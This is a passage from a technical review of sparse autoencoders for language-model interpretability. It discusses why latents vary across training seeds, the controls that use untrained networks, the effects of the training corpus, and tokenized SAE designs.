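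The two studies used different criteria, so the 10% of latents that were unstable in one can't be compared directly with the 35% that had no partner in the other. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions and let several latents match the same partner. They also studied a different model and a smaller dictionary, and the unstable share varies widely with such settings. In GPT-2, 22% of latents were unstable in an early layer, compared with 3% in a late one. In a middle layer of Pythia 160M, the unstable share rose from 6% to 47% as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, but in the early GPT-2 layer the same increase in size lowered it from 22% to 9%. Paulo and Belrose had found less overlap in larger dictionaries. Both teams found that allowing more active latents per token makes a TopK dictionary less repeatable.

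Longer training helps only up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training budget from ten million to ten billion tokens, the unstable share of features fell early and then levelled off near 8%. The stable share was still growing slowly.

### Fragments of words and whole phrases

Stable latents matter more than unstable ones to the SAE's reconstruction and to the model's next-token predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues showed this by switching off random sets of each kind. Unstable latents fire less often, on about 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers switched off four times as many of them, which more than makes up for the difference in frequency. Switching off the unstable set still did much less damage to both the reconstruction and the predictions.

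The two groups also have different kinds of labels. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model label the latents, kept the labels with a detection score above 0.7, and counted how often certain words appeared in them:

| Word in the label | Unstable latents (1,020) | Stable latents (6,547) |
|---|---|---|
| substring | 38.9% | 11.3% |
| starting | 27.6% | 5.2% |
| letter | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| phrase | 4.1% | 32.0% |
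| construction | 0.8% | 6.0% |

Typical unstable latents respond to "Tor" at the start of a word or to words containing "cran". Typical stable ones respond to reflexive pronouns, to "no longer" and similar negations, or to "so as to" and other ways of expressing purpose. The two groups' labels differ enough that OpenAI's GPT-5, after seeing 100 examples marked by group, correctly sorted 88 of 100 new labels without being told what the groups were.

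The labelling model had passages from only one SAE and no information about other seeds, yet the kind of label it wrote helps predict whether a latent will return when training is repeated. This is evidence that a category of latents can be projectible, and some of the best so far that sorting latents by what they respond to captures more than the wording of a rubric.

However, these labels predict stability better than instability. Stable latents are so much more numerous that, based on the table, about 740 of them have "substring" in their labels, compared with about 400 unstable latents. A latent with such a label is therefore still more likely to be stable. For "phrase", the counts are about 2,100 stable and 40 unstable, so within these two groups a latent with that label is almost certainly stable.

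Stable and unstable latents divide roughly into those for whole words or phrases and those for word fragments, not into contextual and token-level latents. One stable latent responds to the word "firm" and another to the word "lock", and the usual schemes would count both as token-level. Putting both "Tor" and "firm" in a single token-level class would obscure much of this difference.

Some of the difference may come from the labelling. One unstable latent is labelled "words starting with 'Rum', 'mist', and 'of'", followed by a few examples, which reads like a list of unrelated things. When passages have little else in common, a labelling model may describe their spelling. If so, some surface-form labels would belong to latents that have no single subject, although the minimum detection score should have removed the worst cases.

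Frequency could also explain part of the pattern, since Gerasimov and colleagues did not adjust the label counts for it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M and compared matched latents from different seeds. The average cosine between matched latents was 0.51 for the rarest and 0.96 for the most frequent. A latent for a rare string may fail to return just because few training tokens help determine its direction.

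But frequency only weakly predicts whether an individual latent will return. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, used statistics from a single training run to predict which latents of Pythia 70M would return in two other runs. They scored each predictor by the chance that it ranks a random stable latent above a random unstable one, so guessing scores 0.5. Frequency alone scored 0.61, and a combination of six statistics scored 0.87. Nobody has tested whether the wording of a label still predicts stability once these statistics are known.

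### The plane returns but its axes do not

An unstable latent may correspond to nothing in the network, or it may reflect one of several equally good ways to divide a region that every SAE finds. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the second explanation is often correct.

For GPT-2, they computed the effective rank of the unstable latents' decoder directions, which is roughly the number of dimensions that the directions fill evenly. In the model's 768-dimensional activation space, the unstable latents had an effective rank of about 450 to 500, compared with about 620 for an equally large set of stable latents. The main axes of one seed's unstable latents also fitted the unstable latents of other seeds well.

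A region of 450 dimensions takes up more than half the space, so some overlap is unavoidable. Gerasimov and colleagues provide better evidence with a classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions alone. It worked almost as well on a seed not used in training, with an F1 score of up to about 0.73. If a tenth of latents are unstable, labelling every latent unstable would score about 0.18. The unstable latents of different SAEs therefore tend to point into the same part of the space, even though few of them match individually.

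To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic activations with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. When they trained TopK SAEs from several seeds, the 80 unrelated features reappeared almost every time. The 20 in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, but the subspaces their latents spanned were much more similar across seeds than they would be by chance.

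The individual directions in a plane are hard to recover because different pairs of directions can produce the same sum. Suppose two features in the plane point at 30 and 60 degrees and are equally active. Their sum points at 45 degrees. Two latents at 20 and 70 degrees can rebuild the same sum if their strengths are about 7% higher. Both solutions use two latents and make no error, so a TopK SAE's training loss on such an activation is the same for both, and the pair it learns can depend on the random seed.

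Even the plane seems to return only approximately. Twenty latents spread around a plane would almost always include one within 45 degrees of any direction in it, which would count as a match at a cosine threshold of 0.7. A reappearance probability of 0.25 therefore suggests that many of the learned latents also point partly outside the plane, or that the SAEs used few latents for it.

The 20 features and the plane in this synthetic model are real because the experimenters put them there, but the latents that represent the features do not match them accurately. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the true directions by taking activations on which exactly one unstable latent was active, subtracting the contribution of all the stable latents, and clustering the remainder. This required knowing the number of features, which nobody knows for a language model. The synthetic model also shows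 only that a shared low-dimensional region can produce unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent in GPT-2 arises this way, and other structures that need several dimensions, such as curved families of features, might cause the same ambiguity.

The subspace account also casts doubt on stable latents. If many latents crowd into a region that every SAE finds, a latent there might pass the 0.7 threshold just because some direction in the other dictionary happens to lie nearby. Lim and colleagues had reason to worry about this, because the best single predictor of stability in their study, scoring 0.82 on its own, was crowding, the average cosine between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They had expected crowding to reduce stability, because every seed would learn an isolated direction but could learn different directions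 in a crowded region.

They therefore checked whether matched latents fire on the same tokens. The activation strengths of a stable latent and its match had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had almost none (0.03 or less). Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions, where accidental matches should be most common. They also randomly rotated the other dictionary, which keeps its crowding but destroys any correspondence between the two. After the rotation, crowding predicted no better than chance. The stable latents in this study were the same in each run, at least in what they respond to. Testing whether they also have the same effect on the model's computation would take a separate experiment.

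### Important latents that do not return

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the latents ranked highest in importance were less stable than latents chosen at random, the opposite of what we would expect if stable latents carry most of the signal. They measured a latent's importance by how much the model's predictions worsen when it is set to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents.

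The cause is a single dominant direction. Transformers produce enormous values in a few dimensions at a few token positions, which researchers call massive activations. As a result, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models that Delisle and Tan tested lies along one direction. Every SAE has to rebuild it accurately, but there are many ways to do so. Let p be the dominant direction and q any direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. An SAE can rebuild an activation of 10p in either of these ways:

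- One latent points along p and has a strength of 10.
- Two latents point along (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2, each with a strength of 10/√2, or about 7.1. Their q parts cancel.

A TopK SAE that allows 64 active latents has room for either solution, and its training does not penalize strong activations. Since q could be almost anything, different seeds can produce different latents. These latents look important because switching off the first of the pair changes the reconstruction to 5p − 5q, which contains a large component that was never in the activation. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the parts of the top latents perpendicular to the dominant direction, and this caused 88% to 100% of the damage.

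Here the dominant direction is a real property of the network, but the latents that divide it up are artifacts of the training run. The measure of importance also partly explains why some top latents lack a match. When Delisle and Tan replaced a latent's activations with other values it takes when active, instead of setting them to zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 latents had a match. The same change left the figure at 27.5% in Pythia 1.4B.

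These latents make up only about 1% of a dictionary, so they do not contradict the results of Gerasimov and colleagues, who switched off latents at random and would have hit few of them. They also cannot explain most seed dependence. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 latents in the affected models had a match, but the figure for whole dictionaries stayed between 44% and 68%.

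A penalty on strength has a similar effect on the top latents. In the example, the pair of latents has a total strength of 14.1, compared with 10 for the single latent, so an L1 penalty favours the single latent. When Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. Although an L1 penalty favours a single latent, the number of latents that lie only partly along the dominant direction rose from 65 to 1,307 per dictionary, and 72% of them now had a match in other runs. The penalty made the SAEs divide the dominant direction more consistently across runs, but it did not reduce that direction to one latent.

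### Training methods that agree more often

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared sparsity rules on the same GPT-2 layer with dictionaries of the same size:

| Sparsity rule | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
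| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The L1 SAE has almost no unstable latents, but it leaves about 17% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11% for TopK. JumpReLU reconstructs almost as well as TopK with about a third as many unstable latents, so the loss in reconstruction depends on how an SAE achieves stability.

Song and colleagues report a different order. They matched latents one-to-one between runs and averaged the absolute cosine between the matched latents. TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M reached about 0.80, and L1 SAEs scored lower. Song and colleagues argue that researchers should make consistency between runs a goal in its own right, because otherwise every new SAE needs new labels, and nobody can replicate a circuit (a set of latents that together carry out a computation) built from latents that do not return. They add that even if an SAE is just a useful decomposition, it is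 more useful if its parts are stable.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each study counts. An average of 0.80 does not mean that 80% of latents are shared. The average also includes latents that almost never fire, and Song and colleagues' L1 SAEs had many of these, which lowered their average. Song and colleagues also chose the settings that made each design most consistent, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues compared designs at similar sparsity. The ranking of sparsity rules by stability therefore depends on the measure and the settings, although Paulo and Belrose, as well as Delisle and Tan, also found L1 SAEs more repeatable than TopK SAEs.

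A dictionary can also become more consistent by shrinking. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. The share of live latents that recurred under a strict criterion rose from less than 2% to about 35%, but the penalty left about 90% of the latents dead. In the one configuration with exact numbers, 1,699 of 16,384 latents stayed live, so 35% is about 600 latents, compared with at most about 330 before. They suspect that most of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, but they did not test an ordinary SAE of that size.

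Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary of 16,384 latents from those that had reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained about as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. A dictionary built from the latents that had reappeared least often did worse than one that started from random directions and had the same amount of training. A dictionary can therefore be stable and reconstruct activations well, although this method needs several SAEs to produce one. During the further training, some latents drifted towards directions that recur less often, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

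### Does agreement mean that the latents are correct?

Mathematics gives one case in which it must. Song and colleagues draw on a theorem that assumes every activation is exactly a sum of at most k dictionary directions, and that no two different combinations of k directions produce the same activation. Given enough suitable examples, every dictionary that fits them is then identical apart from the order and scale of its latents. For a dictionary of m latents, the number of examples in the theorem is

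n = k · C(m, k)²

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents out of m. With 16 latents and k = 3, this is 940,800. Song and colleagues needed only 50,000 in a test of that size, where TopK SAEs recovered the true features with an average cosine of 0.97.

A language model may not satisfy these assumptions. Twenty features in a plane violate the second assumption if two of them can be active together, because different pairs add up to the same point. The theorem is consistent with what Gerasimov and colleagues found, and it indicates which features to distrust. Real SAEs also do not fit activations exactly. Even the TopK dictionaries in the table leave a tenth of the variance unexplained.

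Latents can be accurate even when runs disagree. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on synthetic data with 80 true features. The SAEs recovered the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.95 but agreed with each other at only 0.77. The first average includes only the best latent for each true feature, while the second also includes the surplus latents, which can differ from run to run. Some orphans in a large dictionary could be surplus latents of this kind.

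The strongest case for treating agreement as a sign of accuracy comes from Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. An ordinary SAE computes all the strengths in one quick pass, which often gives imperfect values, and training then adjusts the dictionary to fit them. ConSDL works as follows:

1. Search for the sparse set of strengths that best rebuilds each activation with the current dictionary, using an L1 penalty.
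2. Keep the latents this selects, but refit their strengths without the penalty, which would otherwise make them too small.
3. Update the dictionary to reduce the remaining error, with a further penalty on latents that are active together and point in nearly the same direction.

Choi and colleagues tested ConSDL on synthetic data with 3,072 to 12,288 known features in 768 dimensions. In some versions all features were equally common, and in others a few were much more common than the rest. ConSDL recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 versions, including those where ordinary SAEs failed. Across methods and versions, dictionaries that agreed more between seeds also recovered the true features better, with a correlation of 0.90. The same correlation for feature strengths was 0.99.

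That is good evidence that low agreement is a warning sign, but the correlation combines easy and hard problems, and both agreement and accuracy fall sharply on the hard ones. The true features also pointed in random directions, so no large group of them shared a plane. Choi and colleagues say that consistency does not establish that an SAE has recovered the true features.

On activations from two vision models and two language models, ConSDL's latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 with their partners in other runs. This is 17.6% higher than the average of six other designs but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. Near-duplicate latents can also raise the score. Removing the penalty on similar latents raised ConSDL's score on Pythia 160M from 0.81 to 0.84, but about a quarter of its 12,288 latents were then near-copies of others.

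L1 SAEs give a more direct example of how different runs can repeat the same mistake. The sparsity penalty favors absorption whatever the seed, so a merged latent such as the one for "short" should return reliably, and the "starts with S" latent should again fail to fire on that word.

A dictionary can also work well without recurring across training runs. Braun and colleagues trained SAEs only to preserve the model's output, without requiring them to reconstruct its activations. These SAEs needed about 28 active latents per token, compared with 69 for ordinary SAEs, for the same loss in the model's performance. But they learned quite different latents from different seeds, and they changed the activations in the model's later layers. When Braun and colleagues also required those later activations to match the original model's, the latents became repeatable again. *Diminishing Returns of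 Data in Sparse Autoencoders* likewise holds that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducibility.

Two methods that are each fairly consistent can still divide the same subject differently. On Pythia 160M, Choi and colleagues found that the L1 method had one latent for baseball, while ConSDL had separate latents for team names, pitching and field positions, which seldom fired on the same tokens. Larger ConSDL dictionaries also divided topics more finely. For example, a latent for plants in a small dictionary corresponded to latents for species, cultivation and flowers in a larger one. Repeating either method with new seeds could show that its latents return, but not whether the network has one baseball feature or several.

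## What the training data contributes, and what appears in untrained networks

An SAE could learn a baseball latent in every training run without revealing much about the network. Articles about baseball share a vocabulary, so they will produce similar activations in almost any network that processes their words. An SAE may then learn a latent for this cluster of text even if the network doesn't use it. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which capture statistical patterns in a layer, from features of the model, which its computations use. In one of its examples, a network receives pairs of numbers that always lie on the same complicated curve, but it treats the two numbers as unrelated. Someone who studied only the activations would find the curve and might conclude that the network had learned it.

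### The giraffe argument

To illustrate this worry, a post on an online forum describes a network that draws any animal a user asks for. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and the next thirty use only those numbers to determine which shapes to draw. The later layers have no variable for "giraffe", but an SAE trained on their activations would probably learn a giraffe latent, an elephant latent and so on, because it could then represent each animal with one active latent instead of as many as fifty for its attributes. A larger dictionary might also add a latent for "fat giraffe".

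The giraffe latent would have an accurate label. It would also pass a common causal test, since switching it on would set the fifty numbers to a giraffe's values and make the network draw a giraffe. A better test is to set the numbers to a combination that no training image contained, such as a unicorn's. The network could draw a unicorn too, which would be hard to explain if its later layers worked from a list of animals.

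One reply in the same discussion is that language models differ from this network because they handle a huge number of tasks, but only about one at a time, and a dictionary of limited size has to cover them all. An SAE that could describe animals with either fifty attribute latents or a thousand animal latents may learn the fifty, which leaves 950 latents for other subjects. This is plausible, but it makes the answer depend on dictionary size. Apollo Research also describes a case where sparsity itself favours attributes. Suppose an input has k active properties from each of two lists. A dictionary with a latent for every combination needs k² active latents, while one with separate latents for each list needs 2k. The combinations are sparser when k = 1 (1 against 2), but the separate lists are sparser when k = 3 (6 against 9). The network doesn't have to use the sparser description in either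 case.

*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* changes the example so that neither the list of animals nor the list of attributes is sufficient. A language model has directions for a thousand animals, all within a space of fifty attributes. Some of its circuits read "elephant" to look up facts about elephants. Others read "size", which the model also uses for houses and economies. The animal latents and the attribute latents each add up to the whole activation, so a dictionary with both at full strength would add up to twice the activation. Halving every strength corrects the sum, but then no latent has the value that a circuit reads.

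A critic in that discussion objected that the attributes are the real units and an elephant is just a combination of them, like a red triangle. Bushnaq replied that describing the model's computations in terms of attributes would be very complicated wherever a circuit uses "elephant" as such. On this view, "animal" and "attribute" can both be real categories. The evidence for each is that some circuit uses its members, which cannot be established from the passages that activate a latent.

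### Readable latents in untrained networks

If SAEs mostly find clusters in text, they should find some even in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on each model and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Some copies kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token in the network, and others had random ones. As a further control, they ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

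They then scored labels for 100 latents from each SAE with a variant of the detection test, in which the judge decides whether marked tokens activate the latent. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest model, the random networks scored lower, but the gap narrowed as models grew. The noise control shows that scoring above chance requires a consistent relation between words and activations, which a random network also has.

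A short calculation shows why. Suppose each input x is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

W changes the directions from D to WD but leaves the sparse strengths z the same, so an SAE may be able to recover z even though W contains nothing learned. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, which can add sparsity. When Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian noise through a small random network, SAEs could describe the outputs almost as sparsely as when the inputs had been built from sparse features. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve the sparsity of text or create more.

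The simplest sparse structure in text is the identity of the current token, since each position holds one token out of tens of thousands. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a version of their one-layer model with random weights. They found many latents for single tokens, such as "span" and "nature", but could make little sense of the others. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum thread about the newer result, one participant argues that such latents explain the similar scores, because activations are easiest to predict when the label is "activates on this token". The participant adds that an SAE trained on a random model would not find latents for position in the text, which occur in trained models.

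Trained embeddings can produce latents for groups of related words as well as single tokens, even when the rest of the network is untrained. In an informal experiment, researchers randomised all of Pythia 70M except its embeddings and found latents that fired on groups such as "make", "makes" and "making". Zeng and colleagues would put such a latent in their word-family class.

### Measures that do tell them apart

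Heap and colleagues found a clearer difference when they measured how many tokens a latent responds to. Let p(v) be the share of a latent's activation that falls on token v in its top passages. The entropy is

H = −Σᵥ p(v) ln p(v)

A latent that fires only on "span" has an entropy of 0. One that fires equally on "Mr", "Ms" and "Dr" has an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.1, and one that fires equally on 100 tokens has about 4.6. Average entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, but it was generally lower in random models and did not rise.

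Entropy is still a poor substitute for sorting latents into categories. The noise control also had high entropy, because its latents fired on arbitrary tokens, so high entropy suggests an abstract latent only if the label also predicts well. Low entropy doesn't distinguish a latent that fires on every "P" from Bricken and colleagues' contextual latents, which fire on "P" only in particular contexts, because both would have entropy close to 0.

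Trained and untrained networks differ more sharply in how often latents recur across random seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their seed comparison on a GPT-2 with random weights, which they call a dead-salmon control after a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish. Over a wide range of cosine thresholds, the share of stable latents fell sharply and most latents were unstable, but latents from the random network could still get high detection scores.

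This is also evidence against the strongest version of the worry about text. The trained and untrained networks processed the same kind of text, so clusters in the text alone cannot explain why so many latents reappear in the trained one. Training must have added structure that makes them repeatable, though it might still have sharpened some clusters that no later layer uses, as in the network that draws giraffes.

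The result is surprising if random networks mainly yield single-token latents, since one might expect every seed to find the same tokens. One possible reason is that the SAEs had only 16,384 latents for GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens. Without a trained network to make some tokens matter more than others, each run may assign its latents to a different subset of tokens.

How much structure an SAE finds in an untrained network also depends on the data. Heap and colleagues discuss earlier work on chess, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because its concepts tend to be rare and therefore sparse. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare, so an SAE may not detect it from the moves unless the network has learned it.

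### Random directions in a trained network

A different control leaves the network trained and restricts what the SAE can learn. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B in three restricted versions:

- Frozen decoder: each latent keeps the random direction it started with, and only the encoder and its thresholds learn.
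- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting point has to stay at 0.8 or above.
- Frozen encoder: the directions that latents detect stay random, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

The table gives the variance explained by the JumpReLU versions and the scores of the BatchTopK versions on a fact-editing test. In that test, researchers change latents to make the model name the wrong country for Paris, for example, while keeping its other knowledge about Paris intact. L0 was 160, but the range for the frozen decoder also includes higher values.

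| SAE | Variance explained | Fact editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen version performs close to full training, but its directions are far from random. A latent that starts at r can move to 0.8r + 0.6t, where t is any direction at right angles to r. Its cosine with t is then 0.6, far above chance, so the latent can track a real feature quite well. The versions with truly random parts do clearly worse on both measures.

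The same arithmetic affects whether latents recur across seeds. If two SAEs with different seeds each align a latent with t in this way, the latents share only their t components, so their cosine is about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. At the usual threshold of 0.7, they would count as unrelated. Korznikov and colleagues observed that the loss of ordinary SAEs levels off early, while many directions are still near their starting points, and suggest that SAEs may reduce the loss through small adjustments. If so, some of the disagreement between seeds may come from the random initialization.

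Labels describe when a latent fires, which depends on the encoder, so they need a separate comparison. The average explanation score was 0.90 for fully trained BatchTopK SAEs and 0.88 for soft-frozen ones, but the soft-frozen encoder was free to learn. The frozen encoder is therefore the better control. About 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5. This suggests that latents with random encoder weights can often be labeled, though much less reliably than those with learned weights.

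Some of the closeness may also arise because the tests are too imprecise to detect differences. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) reran standard benchmarks on an SAE for the same layer of Gemma, changing only the benchmark's random seed. When a test predicts a concept from a single latent, two SAEs' scores must differ by about 0.035 to be distinguishable from one run each. On this kind of test, Korznikov and colleagues report 0.72 for full training and 0.69 for a restricted version, a gap smaller than that threshold. A newer version of the test, with 113 datasets instead of five, can detect a difference of 0.004. Chanin also found two other benchmarks whose scores could fall as an SAE trained for longer, which makes them poor evidence for or against any SAE.

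Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. Their controls also test a narrower question than those of Heap and colleagues. The restricted SAEs yielded readable latents for abstract subjects such as kindness and future deadlines, but they were applied to a trained network, which may well represent those subjects. A readable label in this setting is weak evidence that the SAE found the direction the network uses, and it doesn't suggest that an untrained network would contain the same concept.

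### Changing the text

The network's training data and the SAE's training data can differ, and researchers choose the latter. Apollo Research notes that the latents an SAE learns depend heavily on this choice. An informal experiment on one layer of GPT-2 Small gives an idea of the size of the effect. It used dictionaries of 12,288 latents, changed one setting at a time, and counted the latents that had a close match by decoder direction:

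| What differed between the two SAEs | Latents matched |
|---|---|
| Random seed | 55% |
| TopK or BatchTopK | 54% |
| K = 16 or K = 64 | 43% |
| The Pile or RedPajama (both large mixed collections) | 29% |
| OpenWebText (web pages) or RedPajama | 24% |
| OpenWebText or TinyStories (simple children's stories) | 15% |
| TinyStories or RedPajama | 6% |

Changing the corpus had a larger effect than changing the seed or the sparsity rule, even though the SAEs compared across corpora shared a seed. These are single comparisons on one small model, so the exact order of these effects may not hold elsewhere.

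There are at least two possible explanations when a latent in one SAE has no match in the other. Children's stories contain no legal citations, so an SAE trained on them has no examples from which to learn a latent for citations, even if GPT-2 represents them. The two SAEs may also divide the same content into different latents. The second explanation probably accounts for part of the gap, because the SAEs reconstructed activations from one another's corpora reasonably well. Training two SAEs on matching text could also make their latents agree for reasons unrelated to the network, which is a concern when researchers compare different language models too.

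The corpus also determines how often each feature appears in the SAE's training data. Korznikov and colleagues built synthetic activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The most common features appeared in roughly one example in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. All four SAE designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them frequent. TopK recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered nearly all of them and the other three designs almost none, so uneven frequency is only part of the problem. Still, when frequencies are uneven, two corpora that cover the same subjects in different proportions can yield different dictionaries, with different shares of latents in each category.

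*FaithfulSAE* proposes training the SAE on text that the language model itself generates, because an outside corpus may contain text unlike what the model learned from. The SAE may then learn latents for inputs that the model does not handle in its usual way. The paper reports better agreement between seeds when SAEs are trained on generated text. This approach removes the arbitrary choice of an outside corpus, but some concepts are still rarer than others in generated text. A concept that the model knows but rarely writes about would still be unlikely to get a latent.

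### How much text an SAE needs

As SAEs are trained on more text, different measures change at different rates. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The table shows results for Gemma 2 2B. A latent has an agreed counterpart if encoder matching and decoder matching both pair it with the same reference latent, and a strict match if both cosine similarities also exceed 0.7.

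| Tokens | BatchTopK: agreed counterpart | BatchTopK: strict match | ReLU: agreed counterpart | ReLU: strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was close to the reference at 5 million tokens and closer at 25 million, so an SAE can seem fully trained by this measure when hardly any of its latents have settled. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports a more extreme case: reconstruction appeared to have converged, but the similarity between decoders from different seeds was within 1.5% of that between random dictionaries.

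An agreed counterpart is weak evidence that two latents represent the same thing. In one such pair, with moderate cosine similarities, the latent from the small run responded to medical topics, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code. Two of the three pairs printed in the paper have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs began from the same random weights. Some of the agreement at 5 million tokens may therefore come from shared initial weights.

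Part of the gap between the strict figure of 29% and 100% is probably ordinary variation between runs, which more text would not remove. Two SAEs trained on all 500 million tokens with different seeds would not match perfectly either. Paulo and Belrose found 42% agreement between seeds after eight billion tokens, though with a different model and sparsity rule.

Explanation scores did not rise steadily with more text, and some SAEs trained on less text scored higher than the reference. The choice of text also mattered. The researchers compared random sampling with a method that picks activations far from those already chosen. This method favours unusual, large activations, and at 5 million tokens it raised the average length of the selected activations by 29%. It gave better explanation scores in 79% of comparisons but worse reconstruction. Selecting SAEs by how readable their latents are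 would therefore tend to favour dictionaries trained on a less representative sample of the network's activity.

### What a readable label is evidence for

A label can accurately predict when a latent fires even if training the network did not produce that latent. Testing whether a category reflects training requires applying the same procedure to an untrained copy of the network. If half the latents from both the trained network and the untrained copy were token-level, that percentage would not be evidence of what the network had learned.

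By this standard, the token-level category is the weakest. Latents for single tokens appear in random networks, and latents for word forms can appear when only the embeddings are trained, so belonging to this category is poor evidence that a latent reflects learning. Still, not every token-level latent is an artifact. The digit latent for base64 text, for example, matched a difference in the model's predictions.

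Contextual and abstract categories do better on this control, since latents activate on a wider variety of tokens in the later layers of trained networks but not in those of random ones. This evidence is indirect, because entropy measures that variety and not whether a latent is contextual or abstract. In a direct test, a judge would apply one rubric to a mix of latents from the trained and random copies without knowing which copy each came from. Even a large difference would not answer the giraffe argument. It would show that training produced the category, but researchers would still have to find out whether later layers use the latents in it.

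## Token-level, contextual and abstract features under different training objectives

Researchers choose an SAE's training objective as well as its training text, and the objective affects how many latents are token-level, contextual or abstract. Under the standard objective, the SAE reconstructs each token's activation from that activation alone. Several newer designs also use neighbouring tokens or whole passages. Comparing them with standard SAEs on the same network shows how much the three-level scheme depends on the objective.

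### How much of a standard dictionary is token-level

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) studied a public SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. They gave the model single tokens, each preceded only by the beginning-of-sequence token, and found that these inputs activated 76% of the latents. Some latents did not fire on any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and Dooms and Wilhelm found that these had more interesting meanings.

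The 76% probably overstates the size of the token-level class, because a latent that fires on an isolated "P" might fire on "P" only in certain contexts in ordinary text. When Dooms and Wilhelm used the single-token results to predict what activates each latent, they got the top token right for 39% of the 76% (about 30% of the whole dictionary) and at least one token right for 66% (about 50% of the dictionary). They also estimate that 35% to 45% of latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. The token-level share of this dictionary could therefore be from 30% to 76%, depending on the criterion.

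Dooms and Wilhelm give two reasons for the large share. First, some short sequences occur millions of times more often than others, so an SAE can reduce its average error quickly by learning the common ones. Second, activations depend mostly on nearby text. In GPT-2 Small, the last three tokens alone usually produce an activation close to the one the full text produces.

Their remedy is to add a table with one vector, w(t), for each token t in the vocabulary:

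x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + w(t)

In a tokenized SAE, each token's vector starts as the activation for that token without context, and training then adjusts it. The latents only have to supply what the context adds. Fewer than 5% of latents fire on any single token, and tokenized SAEs match the reconstruction of ordinary SAEs with about 25% fewer active latents. In a blind test, 20 latents per SAE were rated on a scale from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning. The average was 1.7 for a TopK SAE and 3.0 for its tokenized version, although Dooms and Wilhelm caution that the samples are small.

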